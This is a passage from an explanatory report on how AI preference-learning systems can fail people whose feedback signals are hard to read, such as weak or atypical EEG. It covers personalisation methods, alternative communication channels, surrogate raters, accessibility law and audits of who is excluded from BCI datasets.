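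Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, who each chose between two answers 30 times. The first 15 choices set each volunteer's weights. In the other 15, volunteers compared an ordinary GPT-4o answer with a version rewritten to suit them, and they preferred the rewritten one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57–77%). Nobody saw a rewrite based on another volunteer's choices, so it is unclear how much of this preference came from personalisation.

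The system also received the volunteers' choices without errors. When someone is nearly indifferent between the options, 15 perfectly read choices carry as much information as about 42 of Mara's or 375 of Jonas's.

*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) builds each user's profile partly from the feedback of particular other users. It links every user to the answers they liked and disliked, and a neural network passes information along these links, so two users can inform each other's profiles even if they never judged the same answer. A new user's profile is a weighted average of existing profiles, with more weight on users whose predicted preferences better match the new user's judgments.

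The test used 10,000 simulated users in two or four groups with different priorities, such as helpfulness and honesty. With four groups and 16 answers from each new user, CoPL predicted new users' preferences with 61.6% accuracy, compared with 55.7% for one shared model. Separate models trained on each group's true preferences reached 61.3%, so CoPL did no worse despite having to infer the groups.

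Misreadings can lead such a system to borrow from the wrong people. Suppose Jonas answers eight questions on which two groups disagree, and the system assigns him to the group that matches most of his answers as it reads them. It will choose the right group 97% of the time if it reads each answer with an accuracy of 0.8, 71% of the time at 0.6, and 13% of the time at 0.3. Someone with a reversed signal would nearly always be assigned the other group's tastes.

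Even moderate label errors may hurt a model's performance. Choi and colleagues trained models for individual users on predicted labels, about 15% of which were wrong, and these models scored 58%. Models trained on correct labels scored 65%. Choi and colleagues attribute the gap to the wrong labels.

A person who resembles nobody in the data is harder to help. CoPL's weights are positive and add up to one, so a new profile is always a weighted average of existing ones. If existing users' preferences for short answers range from −2 to 1, CoPL can assign at most 1 to a person whose true value is 3. PReF allows any weight, so it can represent unusually strong tastes, but only for qualities on which people in its data already differ. If none of them used a screen reader, PReF may have no function for how well an answer works when read aloud, and then no weights could express that Jonas cares about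 this. All of CoPL's simulated users came from known groups, so the experiment didn't test how well the method works for outsiders.

Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, use a more cautious rule. Their method pools two people's data only if

distance between their estimated preferences < γ − α(C₁ + C₂)

Here γ is the largest difference that still counts as similar, C₁ and C₂ are the margins of error for the two people, and α sets how cautious the rule is. With γ and α both equal to 1, the rule pools two people with margins of 0.3 if their estimates differ by less than 0.4. If Jonas's margin is 0.8, the right-hand side is negative and he borrows from neither of them, even if their estimates are identical to his. This protects him from bad matches, but he has the least information of the three and gets no help from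 the others.

The published margin of error depends on which questions a person answered, not on how accurately the system read the answers. Without a correction, the system would treat Jonas's and Mara's estimates as equally reliable, and the rule wouldn't protect him.

### Choosing the next question

PReF also chooses which questions to ask. At each step, it finds the combination of qualities it is least certain about and generates two answers that differ strongly in that respect for the user to compare. With 15 questions chosen this way, it performed as well as it did with more than 40 chosen at random.

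The saving comes from skipping questions that would add little information. Suppose tastes in length and formality each have a variance of 1 across the population, and the system has asked one user 20 questions about length and one about formality. With perfect readings, the remaining variance is 0.17 for length and 0.8 for formality. Another question about length would lower the variance by 0.007, while one about formality would lower it by 0.133, 20 times as much.

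For Jonas, the same two questions would lower the variance by 0.007 and 0.010. After 20 questions, the estimate of his taste in length is still so uncertain that another question about length is almost as useful as one about something else. In this simple model, choosing questions well saves the least effort for the people who most need a shorter session.

Liu and colleagues prove that if earlier questions neglected some of the d qualities, one well-chosen question can be worth up to d ordinary ones. In their experiments, however, the system asked 500 extra questions, far more than most people would answer.

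In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) measured how demanding comparisons are for people with disabilities. Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis compared videos of a kitchen robot that differed in its speed, its distance from the user and how often it announced what it was doing. Participants had completed about 41 of the 153 comparisons when the researchers stopped after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. At that pace, 15 comparisons would take 11 minutes, and the 375 that Jonas might need would take more than four and a half hours. Comparing short texts would be quicker, but answering through a brain signal might be slower.

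Tiredness also makes later answers less useful. If it lowers the accuracy of reading the user's signal from 0.7 to 0.55, each comparison gives only about a sixteenth as much information about a mild preference. A system that keeps asking can then exhaust the user while learning almost nothing more.

### Protecting the people who do worst

Training usually maximises the average result, which can mean making a few people worse off to benefit many. A max-min objective instead maximises the result of whoever does worst. Suppose one version of a system gives Mara a utility of 0.9 and Jonas 0.3, while another gives them 0.65 and 0.5. The first version has the higher average (0.6 against 0.575), but training with a max-min objective would favour the second, because Jonas does worst in both versions and gets more from the second.

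*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder form of this idea. Its method also combines base reward functions, and during training gives more weight to users whose choices it predicts badly. This should help people with unusual tastes, but misreadings cause bad predictions too. Even a perfect model of Jonas's preferences, if his preferences are firm, would have an average penalty of 0.67 per recorded choice, close to the 0.69 from guessing. The best possible average for Mara is 0.50. The method would therefore keep giving Jonas extra weight, which would train the model to fit the decoder's errors. Subtracting the unavoidable part of each person's penalty would be fairer, but that again requires knowing how accurately the system reads them.

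A reversed signal makes a max-min objective harmful. Jonas would appear worst off when he was satisfied, so the system would prioritize changing the things he liked.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a compromise between one model for everybody and one for each person. Its method, PREC, sorts users into a few groups and learns one reward model per group. It then repeatedly moves each user to the group whose model best explains their ratings and retrains the models. Ratings from outside a group count at 5% of the normal weight, so that a small group's model doesn't depend on very few people.

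Thirty scripted users rated clips of four simulated walking robots as good or bad, with 50 or 100 ratings each. They differed in how much they valued three qualities, such as stability and energy efficiency. The researchers compared the resulting utilities in three ways:

- the mean over all 30 users
- the mean over the worst-off 30%, which is nine people
- the geometric mean, which multiplies the 30 utilities and takes the 30th root, so very low values pull it down sharply

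With error-free ratings, PREC with three or five groups scored highest on all three measures. It mostly kept its lead when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the ratings. Models for individual users were unstable because each had too few ratings to learn from.

On one robot, the researchers also varied the number of ratings per person. PREC did much better than individual models with 10 to 50 ratings, but with 500, individual models had the highest mean and geometric mean. A single shared model was best or nearly best for the worst-off users when there were few ratings, but it fell far behind when there were more.

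Giving a badly served person their own model works worst when the system has little information about them, which is a serious objection to simply personalising more. Jonas can be in that position even after giving a lot of feedback, because 100 of his ratings carry about as much information as four perfectly read ones. He would probably be better off with a model shared by a group, or even by everybody.

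PREC has not solved his problem either. Its experiments used the same level of error for every user, so the worst-off people did badly because of their tastes, not because their ratings were harder to read. If one person's ratings were much noisier than everyone else's, PREC could easily put that person in the wrong group.

### Minority users and inconsistent answers

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about individual models. It compared eight methods on three datasets. One dataset had eight simulated users, including one who agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A shared model failed to capture this user's preferences, while an individual model captured them well. The method with the best average accuracy, which learns shared and personal preferences together, only partly avoided this failure.

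The two results are compatible because they came from very different amounts of data. The individual models that Dong and colleagues treated as the upper limit had trained on 100,000 comparisons, while PREC's users gave at most 500 ratings. Someone with a weak signal is much closer to the situation of PREC's users.

Fitting a model to individual preferences also lowered its performance on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. If the system has misread the person, they may get the weaker performance without getting what they wanted.

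A person's consistency limits how much personalisation can achieve. Dong and colleagues discuss people who answer inconsistently, but they couldn't test how the methods treat them, because their simulated users were perfectly consistent and the dataset with real raters had no repeated questions. They suspect human consistency is no higher than 0.9, and earlier research suggests that it falls when people have no strong opinion or the options are very similar.

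A decoder can make this limit look much lower than it is. Suppose a shared model predicts 70% of Jonas's real choices, and a personal model would predict all of them. Scored against the choices the decoder recorded, the shared model would get 54% and the personal model 60%. A developer could easily conclude that personalisation is hardly worthwhile for him, even though it would remove every prediction error.

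### Combining channels

A system that can read several channels should rely most on the clearest one. If the channels' errors are independent and satisfaction and dissatisfaction are equally common, the right weight for a channel with accuracy q is ln(q/(1 − q)). The system adds the weights of the channels that indicate satisfaction and subtracts the others.

Suppose the system reads Jonas's EEG with 60% accuracy and his speech with 75% accuracy. It gives the EEG a weight of 0.41 and speech a weight of 1.10, so it follows his speech whenever the two disagree, and its overall accuracy stays at 75%. The EEG still helps the system estimate its confidence, because its answer is right 82% of the time when the channels agree and 67% when they don't. Adding more channels can also raise accuracy. Three channels with accuracies of 65%, 65% and 60% reach about 70% together.

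Each person needs their own weights. A system that used population averages might give speech the most weight, which would be a bad choice for someone with severe dysarthria and a clear EEG. Personal weights can also correct a reversed signal. A channel with an accuracy of 0.3 gets a weight of −0.85, so the system counts "satisfied" on that channel as evidence of dissatisfaction. The fitting procedure in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* works for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, so it could produce a separate estimate for each channel, but the system would need known answers for every channel.

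Independence is a strong assumption here, since one illness can affect several channels at once. If three channels were wrong in the same way, their agreement would look like strong confirmation.

### Asking or falling back

When a reading is too uncertain, a system can ask the user or choose a safe default instead of acting on it. If keeping a bad picture is four times as bad as an unnecessary question, the system should ask whenever the chance of dissatisfaction exceeds 25%. If satisfaction and dissatisfaction are equally common, a "satisfied" reading leaves a 20% chance that Mara is dissatisfied and a 40% chance that Jonas is, so the system would accept Mara's picture and ask Jonas. Being asked is better for Jonas than keeping the wrong number of ice cubes, but it is more work for him, and it only helps if the system can read his answer better than his reaction.

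Liu and colleagues use a cautious default instead. Their method subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each option's estimated value. Suppose a familiar style has an estimated value of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.1, while a more personal style has a value of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.5. The method chooses the familiar style because it scores 0.5 and the personal one scores 0.3. Since the system is uncertain about nearly everything Jonas likes, he would keep getting the default. A cautious default may be fine when it means a slow robot, but long answers aren't a safe default for someone who struggles to read them.

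Shankar and colleagues' robot system turns a user's remarks into ten candidate sets of rules for the robot, and a second language model checks them for faults. If none passes, the system stops and asks a human to review them. But the check covers only the rules' logical structure, so well-formed rules based on a misheard remark would pass.

Letting a system abstain and ask when its confidence is low does little for someone with an atypical signal, because the system gives wrong verdicts with high confidence. To catch these errors, it has to check some of its high-confidence verdicts too.

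### Simulated users and real ones

Of these experiments, only the one by Shankar and colleagues recruited people because of a disability. All the participants could speak or type. Some had mild dysarthria, and the system worked despite the resulting transcription errors, but none had severely impaired speech.

The simulated users in the other experiments usually have settled preferences, and the system receives their choices either without error or with the same error rate for everyone. This makes learning methods easy to compare but leaves out the inequality between Mara and Jonas. Researchers could add it without recruiting anyone by rerunning CoPL, PReF and PREC with a different accuracy for how the system reads each simulated user's choices, including a few below 50%.

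## When should a system offer a different way to give feedback?

A system should offer everybody alternatives from the start. If it waits until it detects a problem, it will miss people with atypical signals, because it misreads those signals with high confidence. If it offers alternatives only to people who declare a disability, it will miss those who would rather not say, and healthy people whose brain signals are hard to read. More generally, accessibility research treats the trouble between Jonas and his picture generator as a mismatch between a person and an interface, and the interface is usually easier to change.

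### Where the mismatch lies

*Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1976) records a debate between two British groups, the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation and the Disability Alliance. The Union defined an impairment as a fact about the body, such as a missing limb or an organ that works badly, and a disability as the disadvantage society adds when it takes little or no account of people with impairments. The Union argued, "It is society which disables physically impaired people." Mike Oliver named this view the "social model" in 1983 (Baldwinson, *UPIAS*, 2019).

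In these terms, Jonas's weak EEG is an impairment rather than a disability. He becomes disabled when a developer makes EEG the only way to complain. The Union pointed out that society hardly excludes people who wear glasses, although their eyes are impaired too. Gaze feedback could exclude them, because glasses interfere with eye tracking. Changing how a system collects feedback can therefore disable people who had no trouble before.

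The Union also insisted that disabled people should control their own lives, with advice and help from others, and accused the Alliance of letting experts speak for them. For preference learning, this implies that users should choose how they give feedback and be able to correct the system's conclusions.

Critics such as the sociologist Tom Shakespeare object that the social model of disability plays down the impairment itself, because pain and fatigue limit people in any society. They have a point, since someone who is exhausted after ten presses of a switch can't give a hundred ratings, however the interface is designed. Systems therefore still need methods that learn from few answers.

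*Ability-Based Design* (Wobbrock, Gajos and colleagues, 2018) turns a similar idea into instructions for designers. Every interface depends on "ability assumptions" about its users. Designers who tell kiosk visitors to "just touch the screen" assume that visitors can raise an arm, extend a finger, see the target and hold steady. They often base such assumptions on their own abilities or those of an average user who may not exist. When the US Air Force compared 4,063 pilots with the average pilot on ten body measurements, none was close to average on all ten. Crashes declined only after it introduced adjustable cockpits.

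In ability-based design, designers start from what people can do, fix poor usability by changing the system, and use affordable parts. The best-tested example is SUPPLE, a program that measured how long each user took to point, click and drag, then generated the layout it predicted would be fastest for that person. In a 2008 study, people with motor impairments were 26% faster and 73% more accurate with these layouts than with the manufacturers' own. SUPPLE had no information about anyone's diagnosis, but it gave people with muscular dystrophy small, closely packed targets, which suited slow, short movements. It gave people with cerebral palsy large targets spread far apart, which suited fast but less accurate movements.

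A system could choose a feedback channel in much the same way. It could ask Jonas to signal "yes" or "no" on cue 20 times with each device he is willing to try, then keep the one that works best. Twenty answers are enough to tell a very reliable channel from a poor one. A channel that is right 60% of the time has less than a 2% chance of getting 17 or more correct. This test works only for deliberate signals, because people can't produce reactions like annoyance on cue. It also only identifies a good channel for Jonas and doesn't show what he likes.

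### Channels people already use

People who can't speak or type have other ways to answer, which specialists call augmentative and alternative communication. Ordinary speech runs at about 150 words a minute. These methods are much slower:

| Method | How it works | Rough speed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch scanning | A screen highlights options in turn and the user presses a switch at the right one | 1–5 words a minute | A late or accidental press picks the wrong option |
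| Eye-gaze board | The user looks at letters on a clear board while a partner opposite follows their eyes | About two minutes for a short sentence | The partner misjudges where the user is looking |
| Partner-assisted yes or no | A partner reads out options and the user blinks or looks up at the right one | Down to two minutes a word when spelling | The partner misses the signal or guesses ahead |
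| Speech-generating device with eye tracking | The user rests their gaze on letters or stored phrases and the device speaks them | 5–10 words a minute, more with practice | The device treats a glance as a choice |

The switch can be a large button or a sensor that detects a puff of breath or a twitch of the cheek. Scanning is slow mainly because the user has to wait for the highlight to reach each letter. Suppose 36 letters and symbols form a six-by-six grid and the highlight moves once a second, first down the rows and then along the chosen row. Reaching a letter takes seven seconds on average, 3.5 for the row and 3.5 for the column, which comes to 1.7 words a minute at five letters a word. Putting common letters first and predicting words makes scanning faster. Mistakes slow it down. Every letter takes two presses, so if 95% of presses are on time, about one letter in ten will be wrong.

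Users seldom need to spell their feedback letter by letter, though. A system could highlight eight ready-made remarks in turn, such as "too long", "too difficult" and "not what I asked for", and let the user select one. At 1.5 seconds per remark, the user would wait about seven seconds on average. The choice would show what to fix and convey up to three bits, compared with at most one for a plain "not satisfied".

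A human partner can also be an unreliable decoder. In facilitated communication, a helper supports a disabled person's hand or arm while they type. In controlled tests in the early 1990s, when researchers showed the two people different pictures without telling them, the typed answers matched the helper's picture. Most helpers didn't realise they were producing the words. So a partner should read a signal that the user makes without physical help, such as looking up for "yes", and preferably shouldn't know which answer the system expects.

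### A slow switch against fast EEG

Suppose Jonas can use a switch to answer one yes-or-no question every ten seconds, and 98% of his answers come through correctly. A decoder could instead read 30 separate two-second stretches of EEG a minute. The table compares these channels using the earlier information formula and EEG accuracies, which were 0.8 for Mara and 0.6 for Jonas.

| Channel | Accuracy | Readings per minute | Bits per reading | Bits per minute | Time to a verdict that is 98% reliable |
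|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 98% | 6 | 0.86 | 5.2 | 10 seconds |
| Mara's EEG | 80% | 30 | 0.28 | 8.3 | About 10 seconds |
| Jonas's EEG | 60% | 30 | 0.03 | 0.9 | About 97 seconds |

The last column assumes that the decoder keeps taking readings until one verdict is far enough ahead. The required lead is three readings for Mara, which takes about five readings on average, and ten for Jonas, which takes about 48.

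EEG therefore carries more information than the switch for Mara but much less for Jonas. The two channels carry equal information at an accuracy of about 74%. A developer who compared them only on people like Mara would pick EEG for everybody and make Jonas's feedback six times slower than it needs to be.

Even this comparison makes EEG look better than it is, because it treats each new stretch of recording as an independent reading of the same judgement, and after a minute and a half Jonas may be thinking about something else. Each press of the switch takes effort, but a system might need only about 16 comparisons through the switch to learn a mild preference, instead of 375 through his EEG.

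### When a carer or relative answers

If neither channel works, a developer might ask someone who knows the person well. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from medicine. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler's 2006 review, *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, combined 16 studies in which people predicted which treatments a patient would want in hypothetical situations. They were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role, or if the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

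Life-support decisions are very different from judging a chatbot's answers, so 68% is only a rough guide. If that figure did apply here, a relative would predict Jonas's preferences more accurately than his EEG does, but less accurately than Mara's EEG predicts hers. The relative's errors would also be harder to average out. Research published in 2001 found that surrogates' predictions resembled their own wishes more closely than the patient's, so asking Jonas's sister 20 times would mostly show what she prefers.

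Relatives generally agree with the person more about visible things, such as mobility, than about pain or mood. Relatives of people with ALS often rate the patient's quality of life lower than the patient does. In a 2011 survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, 47 of the 65 people in the analysis described themselves as happy. A system that learned from relatives' low ratings might treat a contented person as unhappy.

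Carers can have different interests from the people they care for, as well as different opinions. Someone who looks after Jonas all day may prefer a device that rarely asks questions, while Jonas may want one that checks with him often.

Supported decision-making is the main alternative to letting someone else decide. The person chooses supporters, who explain the options, help weigh them and pass on the answer, but the decision remains the person's own. A supporter might read two answers aloud, watch for the person to look up at one of them and enter that choice, whereas a proxy would pick the answer they thought the person would prefer. Research on how well this works is still limited, and supporters can steer a person without meaning to, as facilitated communication showed.

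If Jonas can't signal a choice, a relative's guess is better than nothing. The system should record it as a guess and keep it separate from Jonas's own answers. The system could start from this guess instead of the population average, since Jonas's sister presumably knows more about him than we could infer from strangers. It should then use any later answers from Jonas to move the estimate towards what he wants.

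### Infer silently or ask?

Silent inference saves effort, which matters most to people who find every answer tiring to give. Wobbrock and colleagues recommend that systems learn from everyday use instead of separate calibration tasks, and that users be able to inspect, override and undo whatever a system does automatically. This works well for layouts, because a user can see that the buttons have moved, but a learned preference is much harder to see. Jonas may notice that the answers he gets are long without suspecting that the system has inferred he likes them that way.

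Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies*, set out the objection to asking the user. A person who has to check and correct an AI agent through a brain-computer interface becomes its supervisor, and the slow channel makes every correction laborious. They reply that agents can state how confident they are and ask for clarification when the input is ambiguous. This would reduce the work for Mara, but it wouldn't catch cases where the agent confidently misreads an atypical signal.

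One compromise is to use brain signals only for things that matter less. *Interaction Bandwidths of Non-Invasive BCI for Interactive AI* proposes treating consumer EEG as background information about a person's workload and engagement, which an AI could use to adjust its behavior. Explicit requests would go through other channels. If the system misreads Jonas, it might interrupt him at a bad moment, but it wouldn't infer that he likes a picture he hates.

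A system that learns preferences silently can ask about its conclusions instead of each reaction. Suppose Jonas receives 100 answers a week. Confirming every verdict with his switch would take him nearly 17 minutes, while telling the system once whether he would like shorter answers would take ten seconds and could correct all 100 verdicts.

The system also has to give that one reply enough weight. In the earlier example of an atypical signal, 20 misread reactions left the system with odds of 65,536 to 1 that Jonas liked a style he disliked. If it treats a deliberate "no" from a 98% reliable switch as one more piece of evidence, the odds fall by a factor of 49, to about 1,300 to 1. Jonas would have to say "no" three times before the odds favored the correct answer. A deliberate answer should therefore replace the inference. If his switch seems to have slipped, the system can ask once more.

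The wording of the question matters too. Since the 1980s, researchers have found that some people with intellectual disabilities tend to answer "yes" whatever the question. If asked "You like long answers, don't you?", they might say yes even if they prefer short ones, which would confirm a system's wrong guess. The system can avoid this by showing a short and a long answer and asking which is better, as long as it varies the order.

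### People who don't want to be read

Some people could give a clear signal but don't want to. They may not want a company to hold recordings of their brain activity or face, or they may want to hide irritation to be polite. People who can't speak have as much reason as anyone to keep some reactions private.

A system can't learn from a signal it doesn't receive, so refusing to provide one puts people at some disadvantage, but a developer can keep that disadvantage small. People who refuse should get the same underlying model at the same price, and the system should act on any preferences they state deliberately, without treating their silence as approval. Everyone should be able to decline, because if only disabled users could, declining would reveal a disability.

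A person who can communicate only through EEG can't take the cap off whenever they want the system to stop reading their reactions. They need a deliberate signal that pauses this reading but still lets them communicate, and a helper who knows they may want to use it.

Privacy law offers some protection. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, consent doesn't count as freely given if a person can't refuse without detriment. California's privacy law treats neural data as sensitive. It generally forbids covered businesses from giving worse service to people who use their privacy rights, but it allows a difference that is reasonably related to the value of their data. A company might argue that poorer personalisation is such a difference.

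### What the law requires

As of December 2026, several laws can require another way to operate a system, but none of them clearly requires the system to learn equally well from everyone's feedback.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Another way to give feedback? | What the system learns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN disability convention | Countries that have joined it | Supports the right to one, without a specific rule for AI | No specific rule |
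| European Accessibility Act | Suppliers of listed products and services | Yes, for several kinds of control | No |
| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of AI systems | For high-risk systems, from December 2027 | In part, through rules on data and accuracy |
| US disability law | Employers, governments and businesses open to the public | Often, where a disability prevents effective communication | Apparently untested |
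| UNESCO's recommendation | Nobody; it advises governments | Calls for ways to opt out | Raises the issue without a binding rule |

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities protects disabled people's right to express opinions through "all forms of communication of their choice", explicitly including augmentative and alternative communication. The convention doesn't bind companies directly, but governments that join must ensure that companies offering services to the public take accessibility into account. The United States has signed but not ratified it.

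Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires governments to provide support for using it. In 2014, the UN committee that monitors the convention said that supported decision-making should replace systems in which guardians decide. It also said that if a person's wishes remain unclear after significant efforts to learn them, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, not on their own view of the person's best interests. Governments disagree about whether the convention rules out all substitute decisions, and Australia and Canada declared when they joined that they understood it to allow them in some circumstances. These rules concern legal decisions, so they don't directly cover a relative who rates a chatbot's answers for a disabled person,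 but the principle of following the person's will and preferences fits that case well.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), known as the European Accessibility Act, is the most specific about interfaces. It covers listed products placed on the market after 28 June 2025, including computers, smartphones, their operating systems and e-readers. Products that use speech must offer an alternative to vocal input, and those that need manual control must offer an alternative to fine motor control. Products must also provide an alternative to "biometrics identification and control", allow flexible amounts of time, and work with assistive technologies.

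A phone that accepted feedback only by voice would break the directive's rules. The directive's list doesn't specifically include stand-alone chatbots or EEG headsets, but it does include banking and online shopping, so a chatbot built into a bank's app would probably have to meet the rules for services, unless the provider is a very small business. The directive doesn't define biometrics, so it's unclear whether control by brain signals counts. It also regulates only the controls, so a developer could provide an accessible thumbs-down button and then give its ratings no weight in the reward model.

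The AI Act, which the European Union (2024) adopted five years later, applies more directly to decoders. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so sorting typed complaints doesn't count. An introductory note to the Act lists "satisfaction" as an example of an emotion. The ban therefore appears to cover a decoder that reports "satisfied" from a student's face. It also appears to cover one that reads an employee's EEG, if regulators treat EEG as biometric data.

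The ban protects people from employers who want to monitor their moods. It could also stop an employee with ALS from using the only feedback channel that suits them, unless the medical exception covers it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that authorities had not announced any enforcement action a year after the ban took effect.

Outside work and education, the EU allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. Since August 2026, organisations that use it have had to inform the people they use it on. Amendments in 2026 postponed the heavier duties for this category to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Suppliers will then have to meet the EU's accessibility requirements, a duty that Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act* describes as having received little attention. They will also have to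 use sufficiently representative data and, where appropriate, state how well the system performs for specific groups. These rules could reveal that a decoder works poorly for some groups, but they don't set a minimum accuracy for each person.

In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires governments and businesses open to the public to communicate effectively with disabled people, unless this would be an undue burden or fundamentally change the service. Governments must give primary consideration to the method the person asks for. Neither governments nor businesses may rely on a companion to interpret, except in an emergency or at the person's request. This rule is a useful precedent for limiting feedback given on someone else's behalf. The Act doesn't require anyone to accept an accommodation they don't want. Courts disagree about whether it covers businesses that exist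 only online, so it is unclear whether many AI services are covered.

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act sets more detailed standards for technology that federal agencies buy or use. A product that takes speech input needs at least one mode that doesn't require speech. Hardware generally can't use a single biometric as the only means of control. These rules don't apply to products that a company sells only to the public.

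In November 2025, UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology as non-binding guidance for national policy (UN News, 2025). According to a summary from UNESCO's national commissions, it covers brain recordings, as well as eye tracking, heart rate and skin conductance when someone uses them to infer mental states. In it, UNESCO opposes any coercion to use neurotechnology, calls for easy opt-outs in consumer devices, and warns that employers may discriminate against workers who refuse. UNESCO also asks governments to address "closed-loop environments", in which a system responds to a person's signals and then reads the reaction. Zhang and colleagues' picture generator works this way, so the recommendation describes the technology at issue better than the binding laws do.

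The European Accessibility Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act mainly protect people with impairments, but many people whose signals a decoder can't read have no impairment, including the healthy adults who couldn't steer a computer by imagining movements. If Jonas is healthy too, he may have no legal right to give feedback with a button instead.

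## How can a developer find out who is being left out?

A developer has to test the system on the people it is supposed to serve, count everyone who drops out of the test, and look at the results person by person, because an average can hide the people the system fails. Suppose two systems each have a mean reading accuracy of 80%. The first reads everybody at close to 80%, while the second reads four-fifths of its users at 87.5% and the rest at 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin (0.8 × 87.5 + 0.2 × 50 = 80). The median is even more misleading, because it makes the second system look better although it is useless to one user in five. The accuracy for the worst-read tenth of users shows the difference, since it is close to 80% for the first system and 50% for the second.

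In *The ASME-speller*, ten people tried the sound-based speller and averaged 76%, including one who scored zero. Leaving that person out for moving too much would have raised the average to 84%. The researchers included the zero, but many studies lose such people before the average is calculated.

### How people disappear from the data

Some people are excluded before they reach the laboratory. Cruse, Razaie and colleagues (2026), in *Inclusive electroencephalography practices for Black and Muslim participation*, looked at 76 EEG studies advertised at their British university and found that 42 excluded people by hair texture, with wording such as "No afro/thick hair". In their student survey, about half of the White respondents had taken part in EEG research, but only 5 of the 24 Black respondents had. Some students had stopped volunteering after one rejection, so even a careful count of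 people turned away would miss them. These exclusions are also broader than necessary, because some styles of afro-textured hair, such as cornrows, can leave enough scalp free for electrodes.

Anyone who trains a decoder on public recordings inherits the criteria used to choose the participants. The *Brain Invaders Adaptive versus Non-Adaptive P300 Brain-Computer Interface dataset* (2019) included only people aged 20 to 30 and excluded those whose medical treatment might affect brain activity. The 70 people in *BETA* (2019), a large collection of flicker recordings, had reached the second round of a national contest for high BCI performance. All had used a flicker interface before, and none had a history of seizures, ADHD or brain injury. Keeping people with epilepsy away from flickering lights is sensible, but a decoder's high score on these recordings is weak evidence that it will work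 for beginners or stroke patients.

Screening also excludes people. Pino, Vrailas and Kouroupetroglou (2026), in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, tested a headband that could help people with severe motor impairments. Their 48 participants had no disabilities, and all had to pass a practice session to take part.

Researchers then reject some recordings. *An EEG dataset for handwriting imagery decoding of Chinese character strokes* left out 4 of 25 people, partly for "inconsistent task performance", which could describe a careless participant or one with an unusual brain signal. *Recording the tactile P300 with the cEEGrid* left out 3 of 40, two for bad recordings and one who admitted to not concentrating fully. Both papers give numbers, so a reader can work out how much the exclusions might matter. If a decoder was right 80% of the time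 for the 21 people kept in the handwriting dataset but only 20% for the other four, its average over all 25 would be about 70%. That calculation isn't possible for *Case Report*, a series of five stroke patients, because it gives the number of patients left out only as "several".

Discarding inconsistent answers can also hide who is being left out. In their picture study, Zhang and colleagues compared two button presses and discarded answers that disagreed. If a developer did the same with two decoded readings of each judgement, Mara would lose 32% of her pairs and Jonas 48%. Accuracy on the remaining pairs would be 94% for her and 69% for him, so the system would seem to read him better than it does.

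Filtering can change what a system learns even when people answer directly. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so this filter does not appear to have removed one particular group.

### What audits have found

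The most useful audit is *A systematic review of research on augmentative and alternative communication brain-computer interface systems* (Peters, Eddy and colleagues, 2022). It covers 73 studies, published up to 2020, in which disabled people used a BCI to communicate. Forty-nine did not report whether anyone had withdrawn or been left out. Eight reported accuracy only for people who had passed a performance threshold.

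These gaps make the field's good results harder to trust. In 45 of the studies, disabled participants had a mean or median accuracy of at least 70%. But eight of those studies excluded people for poor performance, and another 30 didn't report whether they had. That leaves seven studies where readers can be confident that the average includes the people who did badly.

Peters and colleagues also found that 41 studies reported no user feedback on what the system was like to use. Only two mentioned participants' medication, although many drugs alter EEG. Peters and colleagues concluded that there is too little evidence to tell whether BCIs work less well for disabled people than for others.

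Other audits looked at who takes part:

- Eddy, Garrett and colleagues (2019), in *Trends in research participant categories and descriptions in abstracts*, covered six international BCI meetings between 1999 and 2016. Disabled people were the intended users in 58% of abstracts and participants in 22%.
- *Exploring individual biases in BCI research and users* examined studies of psychological factors in BCI use. About 62% tested only healthy people, whose average age was 27, compared with 51 in the studies of patients. Where the papers gave enough detail, 42% of participants were women.
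- *Towards affective computing that works for everyone* (2023) reviewed datasets for software that recognises emotions. Most had a mean age between 20 and 30, and many papers gave no criteria for health or disability.
- A review of 700 EEG articles, cited by Fakorede, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Inclusive mobile brain-body imaging achieves equivalent EEG data quality across racial groups*, found that 78% of participants were White.

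Nobody seems to have similarly counted the disabled raters in the large text-preference datasets. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups, but that evidence is about how developers combine answers, not whom they ask.

Some of this exclusion is avoidable. Fakorede and colleagues used brush-like electrodes to record 17 White people and 17 people from under-represented racial groups, and planned sessions around participants' hairstyles. They lost 8.3% of the data from White participants and 9.9% from the others. Only nine people had textured hair, and the system used eight electrodes, so it is unclear whether this approach would work with the 64 that Zhang and colleagues used.

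### A test that keeps count

Suppose a developer invites 100 people to try a system that reads approval:

| Stage | People left |
|---|---|
| Invited | 100 |
| Agreed and met the criteria | 80 |
| Passed the practice session | 70 |
| Gave a usable recording | 64 |
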